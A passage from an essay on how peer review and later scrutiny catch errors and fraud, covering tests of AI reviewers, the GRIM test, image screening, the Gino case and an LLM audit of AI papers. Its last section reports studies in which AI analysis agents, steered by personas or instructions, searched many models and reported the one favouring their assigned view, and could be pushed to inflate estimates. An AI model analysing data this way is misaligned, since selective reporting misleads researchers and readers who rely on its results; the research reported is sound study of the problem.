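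1 − (1 − 2.58/9)³ ≈ 0.64.

So three reviewers would find about 64% of the errors, which is more than twice as many as one. This is too hopeful, because errors are not equally easy to see. Suppose instead that three of the nine are obvious and each reviewer has a 66% chance of finding them, while the other six are obscure and the chance is 10%. The average reviewer still finds 2.58 errors. But three reviewers together now find

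(3 × (1 − 0.34³) + 6 × (1 − 0.90³)) / 9 ≈ 0.50,

or half. They mostly report the same three obvious errors, and the second and third reports repeat much of the first. With ten reviewers the equal-chance calculation gives 97%, whereas the more realistic one gives 77%.

The split between obvious and obscure errors is invented, but something like it appears in the *BMJ* results, where reviewers found biased randomisation far more often than the average error. Editors can make the overlap worse by choosing reviewers with the same training. Three surgeons may all understand the operation but miss the same statistical mistake, so replacing one of them with a statistician will probably help more than adding a fourth surgeon.

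### Tests of AI reviewers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a referee report in minutes, and companies sell reviewing tools built on them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. He listed 62 kinds of error, from faulty statistics to conclusions that generalize beyond the people studied. The models found his first batch so easily that he had to make harder ones, partly by deleting text.

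He gave the altered papers to eleven AI reviewers. Nine were general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in various settings, and two were commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. Another model then compared their reports with the list of planted errors. The best reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set to reason at length, caught 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst, Reviewer3, caught 30. Refine.ink caught 57 and cost about $50 a paper, but it caught the most errors that the others had missed.

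Together the eleven systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. Litvak stresses how much pooling helped, and he is right that the systems often missed different errors, whereas running the same model three times found nothing new. But the systems were far from independent. If each had missed errors at random at its own rate, the chance of all eleven missing any given error would have been about 0.015%, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. As with human reviewers, some errors were hard for everyone, and adding another reviewer of the same general kind did little to catch them.

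### Why missing information is hard to see

For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had removed something from the paper rather than inserted a mistake.

In one case he deleted the study's preregistration details and a sentence stating that the paper reported all measures, experimental conditions and exclusions. Simmons and colleagues had asked authors for this kind of disclosure after using ordinary statistics to produce the false result that students had become younger. Without these disclosures, a reader cannot rule out selective analysis. No system raised the issue, though Litvak thinks a careful reviewer certainly would have.

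A wrong number can contradict another number in the same paper, but a deleted sentence creates no such contradiction, so the reader has to know what should be there and notice that it's missing. Litvak points to an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models had both the original and the shortened version of a document and were still bad at identifying the missing text. His own systems had only the shortened version.

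People have much the same trouble. Most of the early-career reviewers in the interview study described earlier did not ask for missing data or code unless the conference required it. Reminding reviewers does not seem to be enough. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues, in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, start from two trials in which journals reminded reviewers of the key items a paper should report. The published articles were no more complete as a result.

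A reviewer can't complain about everything that is absent, because every paper leaves out nearly all of what happened in the laboratory. Most omissions are harmless, and a report that listed them all would be useless to an editor. A journal would probably do better to require a specific statement from every author, so that a missing one shows up as an empty box on a form.

A completed form can still contain false statements. The retracted paper on high replicability described its main analysis as preregistered, and two outsiders had to read the planning documents to discover that it wasn't. The omissions that mattered most in the earlier cases, such as an analysis that was tried and dropped or a survey that nobody carried out, leave no visible gap in a manuscript. Litvak's deletions are easier to detect because a knowledgeable reader could tell that a sentence was missing.

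### False alarms

A reviewer can catch every error in a paper by objecting to every sentence, so a count of errors caught means little without a count of false alarms. Litvak did not count false alarms. In his test, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments on ten papers, about 70 a paper, and caught 66 of the planted errors. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers had faults of their own, but nobody has checked. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, so part of their advantage may come from commenting more.

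*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The researchers planted 357 errors in mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency, ranging from subtle (a changed second decimal) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). The reviewers read the altered papers and a clean copy of each, so the researchers could see what the reviewers criticized when no errors had been planted. One reviewer, Skepthical, was the team's own. It runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software on equations, and fetches the cited papers to see whether they support the claims.

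Skepthical caught 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5, with long instructions adapted from Skepthical's, caught 61% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. With shorter instructions, GPT-5.5 came within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields. The four kinds of planted error match the four parts of Skepthical, which may have helped it.

Detection rates depended heavily on the instructions and the choice of model. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the planted errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Two smaller reviewing models caught less than 3% in either field, even though at least one had been trained on about 79,000 real referee reports. That training was not enough to make a model good at finding these errors, but it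 didn't necessarily cause the low scores, since small models are generally weaker.

Misreported citations were the hardest planted errors to catch in astrophysics papers. Skepthical caught 47% of them, and no other reviewer caught more than 27%. Claude Code could also look up the cited papers, but according to its logs it never did. In machine learning, where the models seem to have learned more of the literature, several matched Skepthical without opening the sources.

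On the clean papers, most systems rarely made a claim that the judges considered plainly false. Apart from the two small models, every system had a false-alarm rate below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, again excluding the small models, six of the nine systems were below 10%, and the other three ranged from about 12% to 23%. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable than average. Pooled across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so authors have good reason to check such an objection from an AI reviewer before changing an equation.

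These rates are shares of the criticisms, not of the papers. Skepthical made 106 definite criticisms of the 15 untouched astrophysics papers, or about seven a paper, and the judges rejected only about three of the 106. GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence request made 131 on the machine-learning papers, of which 12 were false. An editor who rejected every paper in which such a system found a definite fault would reject nearly all of them. Either untouched papers contain several real errors each, which is quite possible for preprints, or the judges accepted too many false criticisms. The judges were mostly AI models, with software checks for mathematics and numbers. A person checked the scoring for only one paper, and that check covered planted errors but not false alarms.

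### Comparing people with AI systems

Set side by side, the results make AI reviewers look far better than people.

| Test | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 people | 8 in one medical paper | 25% on average |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 people | 9 major errors in each of three medical papers | 29%, 30% and 33% on average |
| Litvak | 11 AI systems | 100 in ten psychology papers | 30% to 71% |
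| Zubeldia and colleagues | 12 AI systems | 357 in 30 astrophysics and machine-learning papers | 1% to 71% in astrophysics, 2% to 81% in machine learning |

We can't fairly compare people and machines from these tests, because nobody gave both the same altered papers. The *BMJ* errors were faults in the design and reporting of medical trials. Zubeldia and colleagues chose errors with a definite location and answer, and left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and doubtful interpretations because these are much harder to score. Litvak included more of these harder-to-score errors, but he adjusted the difficulty until the models began to fail. Their scores would have been close to perfect if he had kept his first batch, and lower if he had deleted more sentences.

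The human and AI reviewers also had different jobs. An unpaid *BMJ* reviewer spent a little under two hours on a paper and could stop after finding a fatal flaw. An AI system has no such reason to stop, and Litvak's made between 12 and 70 comments per paper. A person who had to make 70 comments would surely catch more than three of nine errors, and might well raise more false alarms too. Neither *BMJ* team reported how many of its reviewers' other criticisms were wrong.

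A fair test would give AI systems and human referees the same papers, ask both to list every problem they could find, and have specialists judge the comments without knowing who had made them. No one has done this yet, so the figures support only a narrower conclusion, that the best AI systems in 2026 can catch many errors of arithmetic, algebra and consistency that a busy referee might skip, for well under a dollar a paper. None of these tests measured whether a system could detect internally consistent invented data, which is what Schön and LaCour submitted.

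### Forecasting which findings will replicate

A specialist may doubt a result without being able to point to a mistake. SCORE, the large replication project described earlier, tested whether such doubts predict failed replications. Groups of people forecast whether published claims would replicate, and they were 76% and 78% accurate on their best metrics. Three automated methods for predicting the same outcomes were not consistently effective.

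About half of the papers replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. If a forecaster is right about 77% of the claims that replicate and 77% of those that don't, then 77% of the claims the forecaster expects to replicate will do so. That is a large improvement on 50%, but a journal that published only those claims would reject 23% of the ones that would have replicated.

The words "best metrics" call for some caution, because scoring forecasts in several ways and quoting the highest figure slightly overstates the forecasters' accuracy, just as selective analysis exaggerates a result. But the replications could be wrong too. As calculated earlier, a typical one would detect a small real effect only about 65% of the time, so even someone who knew which claims were true would not have scored 100%.

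All of these papers had passed peer review. The forecasters could not see the outcomes in advance, so they must have relied on the papers or on what they knew about the field, and the original referees had much the same information. Some likely clues are a small sample, a p-value just under 5%, and a claim that would be surprising if true, each of which makes a false positive more likely. None of these is an error, so a referee looking for mistakes can note that 20 people per group is rather few, find nothing wrong, and recommend publication.

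Journals could get more out of their referees by asking each of them, before they see each other's reports, for the probability that the main result would replicate. An editor could average the answers and, over the years, learn whose forecasts were accurate. At present, if a referee recommends a paper that later fails, the journal will probably never tell them.

Finding planted errors, which AI systems have done successfully, has little in common with the task at which SCORE's automated methods failed. A program can detect that two numbers are inconsistent by looking only at the paper. To judge whether a finding is likely to hold up, it has to compare the claim with everything else known about the subject, and Litvak thinks current models can't yet do this the way an expert would. SCORE tried only three automated methods, and others may do better.

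Unlike error-finding, forecasting is weak against false claims that are plausible, because part of a forecaster's skill presumably lies in judging plausibility. Schön's claims were plausible because he had taken them from theory. A forecast would have been more useful against LaCour's result, which was surprising. But an author can't answer a low forecast by correcting anything, and it would be unfair to reject a sound experiment because its result was unexpected. A low forecast is a better reason to ask for the raw data or pay for a replication. Miyakawa asked for raw data when he suspected that some results were too beautiful to be true.

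## How false work is found after publication

People who exposed false work after publication usually had something the referees lacked, such as the original data, a second paper to compare with the first, or a job in the same laboratory.

### What each route needs

Comparing papers exposes false work only if an author has reused something and a reader notices. Schön put the same noise in figures he published separately, and Sohn and McEuen caught him by matching the figures.

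A checker who has the raw data can trace published numbers back to their source, but whoever holds the data can refuse to share them. Surgisphere refused to give its data even to the auditors its founder's co-authors had commissioned. A university can demand files from its employees, but outsiders usually have to wait until an author posts them.

Repeating a study independently takes money, skill and a method described clearly enough to follow, and a failure is easy to blame on whoever repeated the work, as in Schön's case. Just preparing to repeat a study can raise doubts, as Broockman and Kalla found when they tried to recruit voters.

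Insiders can discover that an experiment was never run. In 2011 three junior researchers reported Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and the dean of their faculty at Tilburg University, for inventing data. Investigators eventually found fraud in 55 of his papers. Referees had read those papers, and many of his co-authors had worked with data he gave them. Detection by insiders depends on someone being close enough to the work to notice the fraud and willing to risk their career by reporting it.

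Any reader with a good idea can find a counterexample from the published claim alone, as Heawood did against Kempe's method for coloring maps. But a counterexample can refute only a claim about every case, such as all maps, and experimenters seldom make such claims. Specialists may also doubt the counterexample, as Voevodsky doubted Simpson's for 15 years.

### Testing whether an average is possible

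Some errors are visible in the published numbers. In *The GRIM Test*, Nick Brown and James Heathers describe a check they devised for averages. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means."

Suppose 28 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the total should be 145 or 146. But

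145 / 28 ≈ 5.18 and 146 / 28 ≈ 5.21.

No total gives 5.19, so either the mean or the number of people is wrong.

The test applies only when the answers are whole numbers and the reader knows exactly how many were averaged. If one of the 28 people had skipped the question, 5.19 would be possible, because 140 / 27 rounds to 5.19. The mean must also be calculated without weights or statistical adjustments.

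The test also works only on small samples. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 two-decimal values from 5.00 to 5.99 can occur, so the test would catch about 72% of means typed at random. If each person answers three questions and the paper reports the average of all 84 answers, the share falls to 16%. With 100 answers or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't catch any false ones.

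Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. They found at least one impossible mean in 36 of the tested articles, and several in 16. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. Three of these nine articles needed extensive corrections.

Most impossible means probably result from typing mistakes or unreported missing answers. A fabricator who invents every answer and then calculates the mean will pass the test, so it could not have exposed LaCour's dataset. Still, a referee with a calculator could have found the impossible means before publication.

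### Looking for duplicated images

Biologists often present evidence as photographs of cells or western blots. If the same photograph is labeled as the result of two different experiments, at least one label must be wrong.

The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik did the screening that Miyakawa cites. She examined by eye the figures in 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014, and her colleagues Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang checked her findings. They agreed on problems in 782 papers, or 3.8%.

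Bik and her colleagues distinguished three kinds of duplication: plain copies; copies that had been shifted, rotated or flipped; and images with a duplicated part, such as a single band. A plain copy can easily be a mistake, since a laboratory may have hundreds of similar files, but it is harder to rotate and relabel an image by accident. The team judged that at least half of the problem papers had features suggesting deliberate manipulation.

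The rate ranged from 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. The *Journal of Cell Biology* had been checking images before publication since 2002, which may explain much of its low rate, though careful authors may also have preferred the journal.

A follow-up at one journal suggests that many duplications are honest mistakes. Bik and colleagues screened 960 papers from *Molecular and Cellular Biology* and found duplicated images in 59. The journal contacted the authors, then corrected 41 papers, retracted five and took no action on 13. Editors can't always tell whether an explanation is honest, so the number of retractions is not a reliable count of the frauds.

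Software can now do much of the searching. In 2023 the biologist Sholto David spent months examining hundreds of papers from the journal *Toxicology Reports* and found 63 with suspect images. A commercial program then found nearly all of them and 41 that he had missed. Like the human screeners, the program can detect only reused images, so it misses a photograph that appears once with a false label.

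### The spreadsheets in the Gino case

Francesca Gino was a professor at Harvard Business School who studied dishonesty. Suspicion about her work began with patterns in publicly available data files. Harvard later found that she had committed research misconduct in four studies, which she denies.

The psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, who wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, also run a blog about research methods. Their post *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) examined an experiment from a 2012 paper by Gino and four colleagues. The 101 participants solved puzzles for money and then filled in a form claiming their earnings and travel costs. Those who signed at the top of the form reportedly claimed $5.27 in travel costs on average, compared with $9.62 for those who signed at the bottom. A control group didn't sign.

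The spreadsheet was sorted by group and then by participant number, but a few rows were out of order and one number appeared twice. Ordinary sorting does not produce that arrangement. The suspicious rows in the two signing groups were among the most extreme in the data, and all favoured the hypothesis.

An Excel file is a bundle of smaller files, one of which lists the formulas in the order Excel calculates them. Simonsohn and colleagues explain that a formula keeps its place in this list when somebody moves its row. One suspicious row belonged to participant 7, who appeared in the group that signed at the bottom. In the list, this row came between the rows for participants 3 and 10, both in the control group, as it would have if it had started out in that group.

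The calculation list is inconclusive on its own. Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata* explains that Excel may reorder the list to calculate more efficiently, so a formula can be out of place even if nobody moved its row. *Understanding Anomaly Detection*, a guide to software for this kind of analysis, adds that the list has no dates, covers only cells with formulas, and doesn't show whether a change was a mistake or fraud. The evidence in this case was persuasive because the calculation list, the participant numbers and the extreme results all pointed to nearly the same rows.

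A reanalysis called *The Gino-Colada Affair* tested how much six of these rows affected the result. The difference in claimed expenses between the groups had a p-value of 0.005 with the rows and 0.057 without them. Moving the rows to the opposite signing group raised the p-value to 0.637. That figure is only a rough guide, because the calculation list suggests that several of the rows came from the control group instead.

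Harvard could obtain earlier files, and its outside forensic firm compared them with the published data. *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (2023), by the same three psychologists, reports that the firm matched 90 of the 101 rows to a file from a research assistant. The 11 unmatched rows included all eight participant numbers that the psychologists had flagged. They put the odds of guessing so well at about one in a billion. The firm also concluded that 52% of the responses contained entries modified "without apparent cause", so the public spreadsheet had revealed only a small part of the problem.

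Harvard's report gives the most detail on an experiment from 2020, in which people rated how morally impure a networking event would make them feel and then described it in a few words. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, compared the version of the data on Gino's survey account with the version she had posted. Investigators had found changes in 168 rows, and the reported effect existed only in the posted version. One participant wrote that the event felt "dirty" and gave it the highest impurity rating on every question, but the posted version showed the lowest possible rating for each.

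Gino suggested that somebody with access to her account might have altered the version of the data there, or that an assistant had made honest mistakes. Simmons replied that participants' words matched their ratings in the account's version, but that the relationship was reversed in the altered rows of the posted version. An intruder would therefore have had to turn nonsensical data into sensible data. The argument is strong, though Simmons was not neutral, since Gino was suing him at the time. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that Gino also says Harvard's finding on this study relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' experts disputed.

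The three bloggers had sent Harvard their concerns in the autumn of 2021. As The Harvard Crimson recounts, the business school investigated for 18 months and put Gino on unpaid leave in June 2023, and she sued for $25 million that August. The investigating committee found her responsible for misconduct and recommended her dismissal, as Isaac reported after a judge unsealed the committee's report of nearly 1,300 pages. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025.

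On 2 November 2026 Judge Myong Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims without a trial. He expressly did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims*). He had earlier dismissed her claims against the three psychologists who write the blog Data Colada (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case*). Gino has since asked him to reconsider her claim for breach of contract. Harvard is still pursuing a defamation claim against her, alleging that she produced a falsified dataset in her defence. Data Colada reports that she took down her post about that dataset but did not withdraw what she had said about it.

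Referees could not have found any of this in 2012, because the data did not go online until 2020, after a team that included the original authors had repeated the work. The journal retracted the paper in 2021 because the same bloggers had found fabricated data in another of the paper's studies, which Gino had not run. The public accusations against her experiment came later.

### A language-model audit of published AI papers

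In December 2025, a team from Together AI and several other institutions used a language model to look for errors on a much larger scale. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) sampled 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR.

One automated checker used OpenAI's GPT-5 to read each paper and list mistakes on points that have a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, a faulty derivation or a table that contradicts the text. A second pass by the same model tried to remove false alarms and marked any mistake that might change a result or mislead a reader. The checker did not assess originality, style or the choice of experiments. It cost less than 50 cents a paper.

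The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were mathematical. It marked at least one mistake as potentially substantive in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers.

Members of the team examined all 316 mistakes the checker had reported in 60 papers and confirmed that 263 of them, or 83.2%, were real. Many of the false alarms came from converting the papers to text. In one case the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula as wrong. The team also planted 90 errors in copies of five of its own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them.

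If both rates held for the whole sample, the true average would be

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper.

This is a loose estimate. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and all 60 papers had at least one mistake that the checker had marked as potentially substantive. The people who confirmed the mistakes had built the checker and could see its reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Mathematical objections to machine-learning papers did much worse in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, but that test used different systems and judges, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is real.

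Whether a mistake is substantive is also a matter of judgement. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the human readers marked 86, but only 62 mistakes were marked by both.

Some of those mistakes were serious. One ICLR paper contained a theorem that a certain formula gives different graphs (networks of points) different codes. The checker objected to a step in the proof, and a human reader then found a counterexample with two graphs. The first has two unconnected points labelled 0 and 2, which the formula relabels 1 and 3. The second has two unconnected points labelled 1 and 3, which the formula relabels 0 and 2. The code combines the old and new labels, so both graphs get {0, 1, 2, 3}. In another paper, a single mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

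The average number of reported mistakes at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Later papers were more likely to include their appendices, and the extra pages would add mistakes, but Bianchi and colleagues still found an increase when they checked only the first ten pages. Overworked referees are a plausible cause, since submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. Papers may also contain more mathematics per page than they used to, which the study did not measure.

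### How long exposure took

The table counts the time from publication to the first strong public evidence against the work.

| Case | Time to exposure | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere's *Lancet* paper | 6 days | Comparison with public death counts, and enquiries to hospitals |
| LaCour's canvassing study | 5 months | Failed attempt to recruit for a similar survey, then the posted data and the survey firm |
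| Schön's papers from 2000 | About 2 years | Comparison of figures across papers |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | 7 years | Counterexample (the faulty step took 29 years) |
| Kempe's proof | 11 years | Counterexample to the method |
| Gino's 2012 experiment | 11 years | Patterns in a posted spreadsheet |
| Ego depletion | 18 years | Repetition in 23 laboratories |

These cases are too few and too famous to show which route is generally fastest, but the quickest exposures among them came when outsiders could check a claim against a public record or ask an organisation that was supposed to have taken part. Luck and self-interest also played a role, because several people who noticed problems in the Surgisphere, LaCour and Schön papers were reading them for their own work. Problems in papers that nobody needs for their own work may never be noticed.

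Referees contributed nothing to most of these exposures, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that peer review works because the truth came out. Schön's referees did not have all his papers in front of them, and Gino's did not have the spreadsheet, so we can't blame them for missing what they could not see. Kempe's mistake, the impossible means and the errors that GPT-5 found were all in the text, and the first readers could have caught them.

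The number of retractions doesn't measure how well referees are doing. A field with ten retractions may have published 20 false papers and exposed half of them, or published 100 and exposed a tenth. If retractions rise, referees may be letting more false work through, or more people may be looking for it.

### Citation after retraction

Exposing a paper often does little to stop researchers from using it. In 2021, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider studied citations of 7,813 retracted biomedical papers. Of the 13,252 passages they found that cited one of these papers after its retraction, only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. Researchers generally cited the papers in the same way as before.

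Publicity doesn't always stop researchers from citing retracted papers as support. The Surgisphere papers had been front-page news, but when *Science* later examined 200 articles that cited them, more than half used them as support without noting the retractions. Researchers more often noted the retraction of Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism, perhaps the best-known retracted paper in medicine. Elizabeth Suelzer and colleagues found that about 72% of the articles citing it after its full retraction in 2010 did so.

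Some of the remaining citations are harmless, because an author may cite a retracted paper for a method or background. Many authors probably never see the retraction notice. They may have saved the paper years earlier or copied the reference from another article. Reference software can help by checking an author's list against a database of retractions, as Zotero has done since 2019.

Such software can't flag a finding that has failed to replicate but hasn't been retracted. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy looked at papers from three large replication projects and found that only 12% of later citations to the failed findings mentioned the failure. Most of the papers that failed to replicate contain no known misconduct, so journals have no reason to retract them, and a reader who finds the original will see no sign that anyone has tried to repeat it.

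## AI agents and the choice among many valid analyses

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code interpreter. Given a dataset and a question, an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can choose the variables, fit the statistical models and write up a result without help. SCORE had to recruit 457 people to find out how much published conclusions depend on the analyst. Agents make that kind of study easy to run, but they also make it easy to run many analyses and report only the one that gives the desired answer.

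### Opposing beliefs, identical data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether telling agents what to believe would change what they found. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two short descriptions, each of a scientist with a firm view, such as one who wants tougher immigration laws and one who wants looser ones. They also gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. None of the descriptions called for invented data or a particular result.

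Twenty agents took each side of each question, for a total of 160. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see its earlier results as it went. It then chose one of its 100 models to report.

Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with people on the immigration question, because 73 research teams had already analysed the same international survey of about 150,000 respondents. The comparison used the 42 teams with a clear prior view. For the same one-point rise in the percentage of immigrants, the two camps' estimates of the change in support for welfare differed on average by 2.8 percentage points. The gap between the two groups of agents was 2.0 percentage points, or 72% of the human gap.

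The two comparisons don't match exactly. Miao and colleagues counted a human team as anti-immigration if it strongly expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, but the agents also received political opinions about immigration law. A researcher can easily have that expectation without holding those opinions.

They then shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still reported opposing results, with a gap of 0.008. Although the survey has many respondents, immigration varies only between those 107 combinations, so a shuffled dataset still contains many chance patterns for an agent to find. The gap on the real data was two and a half times as large, so the agents were probably also exploiting real features of the data that show up in only some models.

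The agents disagreed in the expected direction on the other three questions too. The immigration gap also appeared when Miao and colleagues used Codex instead of Claude Code, and when they specified exactly which quantity the agents had to estimate.

The two camps of agents differed much more than the two human camps in how certain their results looked. Researchers often divide an estimate by its standard error, a measure of its random uncertainty, and treat the estimate as statistically significant if the ratio is above about 2 or below about -2. The average ratio differed by 5.7 between the agent camps, compared with 0.6 between the human camps.

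### What reviewers made of the reports

An AI reviewer running on a different company's model read a summary of each reported analysis, covering the data, variables and statistical method, and judged whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%, and all the results above come from those 137. Reports from opposing sides passed at similar rates. But another agent had already checked the code behind each report and repaired the statistics where necessary, so fewer reports would probably have passed as first written.

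People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the reports by the same standard, with three reviewers for each. A majority passed 31 of them, or 78%. The reviewers agreed with each other rather little, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On average, a reviewer passed 69% of the reports. If each reviewer had passed 69% of them at random, a majority would have passed

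0.69³ + 3 × 0.69² × 0.31 ≈ 0.77,

or 77%, almost exactly what happened. This doesn't mean the reviewers were guessing, but it does mean that the 78% tells us little about how many of the analyses were sound. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports. That is also about what two unrelated reviewers with these pass rates would manage, although Miao and colleagues prefer a measure designed for cases where most reports pass, and by that measure the agreement was moderate.

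The low agreement weakens Miao and colleagues' claim that the opposing conclusions came from methodologically sound analyses, because reviewers often miss faults and may have missed some in these reports. It does not weaken their warning that a reader of the final report is unlikely to notice the bias. A reviewer saw one model and had no sign of the other 99, and omissions are especially hard to notice. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's skill in choosing good methods from the integrity to follow the evidence. The summaries the reviewers saw contained evidence about the agents' skill but almost none about their integrity.

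### How the bias got in

The agents' logs show how each analysis changed along the way, which studies of human analysts usually can't. In the first round, agents on opposite sides got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened from round to round, as each agent chose its next ten models after seeing the earlier results. The model each agent finally reported favoured its assigned view more than its average model in the tenth round did. The bias therefore affected both the models that agents tried and the one they reported.

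Two agents, for example, ran a simple regression and got almost the same result, a slight tendency for more immigration to go with less support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration description treated this as consistent evidence. The one with the pro-immigration description wrote that differences between countries probably explained the result, and planned to look at changes within each country instead.

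Either response would be reasonable from a human analyst. Across all the agents' models, looking within countries made a positive estimate somewhat less likely, so the second agent's plan was not a reliable way to get the answer it had been assigned. An agent can end up with a biased result just by continuing its analysis after an unwelcome result and stopping at a welcome one.

Other choices did favour one side. Most models that measured immigration by the share of residents born abroad gave negative estimates, while models that used the flow of new arrivals were more likely to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration description had about twice the odds of using the flow. Both measures are respectable, so a referee would have little reason to object to either.

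The analytical choices largely determined the direction of the result. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict from a description of an analysis whether its estimate would be positive. Given one analysis with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, the program could tell which was which 92% of the time. This is a problem for preregistration when a dataset is already public, because a researcher can explore the data, or have an agent do it, and then register a plan whose result they already know.

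### The price of a wanted result

Each agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, including all 100 models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* reports a similar cost for checking whether published results can be reproduced. Runs with Claude cost about $1.90 to $3.00 and typically took 7 to 18 minutes.

Suppose that 5% of the defensible analyses of a dataset give an extreme result that somebody would like to publish. The probability that at least one of 100 independent analyses gives such a result is

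1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of attempts, and for a result that only 1% of analyses would give.

| Independent analyses | Cost at $1.68 each | Chance of at least one, if 5% give the result | Chance of at least one, if 1% give the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.68 | 5% | 1% |
| 20 | $34 | 64% | 18% |
| 45 | $76 | 90% | 36% |
| 100 | $168 | 99.4% | 63% |

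A person could always do this, but 100 analyses used to take months of skilled work. The agents can run at the same time, so the search might take less than an hour.

These probabilities are too high for repeated runs of one agent with the same instructions, because such runs resemble each other. The 100 models within a single run are even more alike. The 5% is also an assumption about the dataset. If an effect is strong enough, no search, however long, will find a defensible analysis that hides it.

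A person searching for a convenient result doesn't need a biased agent. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same trading data on a large American stock fund and the same six hypotheses. The agents still reached noticeably different results, partly because they measured the same thing in different ways. Someone could ask for a neutral analysis many times and keep the most convenient one. Each request would be proper, so an agent would have no reason to refuse.

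### Why beliefs mattered less in other studies

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that telling AI agents a hypothesis was probably true or probably false had only a modest effect. They ran agents built on four language models 4,946 times. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have policy positions that match their ideology more closely. The other agents received either neutral instructions or instructions to look for evidence in favour of the hypothesis.

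Agents that expected the hypothesis to be true differed only modestly from those that expected it to be false, but instructions to search for support had a much larger effect. Depending on the dataset, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest such instruction than with the sceptical description.

Bertran and colleagues also used an AI auditor, which read each run's full record rather than a summary. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs with neutral instructions or a stated belief, but more than half of those with instructions to search for support. Excluding the rejected runs reduced but did not remove the effect of the instructions. An auditor who can see the discarded analyses evidently has a better chance of catching a selective search, though this auditor used one of the same models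 as the analysts and may have missed the same errors.

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Samuel Asher and colleagues tested the two agents in 640 sessions on four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused a plain request to produce statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues reported that more elaborate instructions could still get agents to inflate their estimates, while merely suggesting a direction shifted the estimates only a little.

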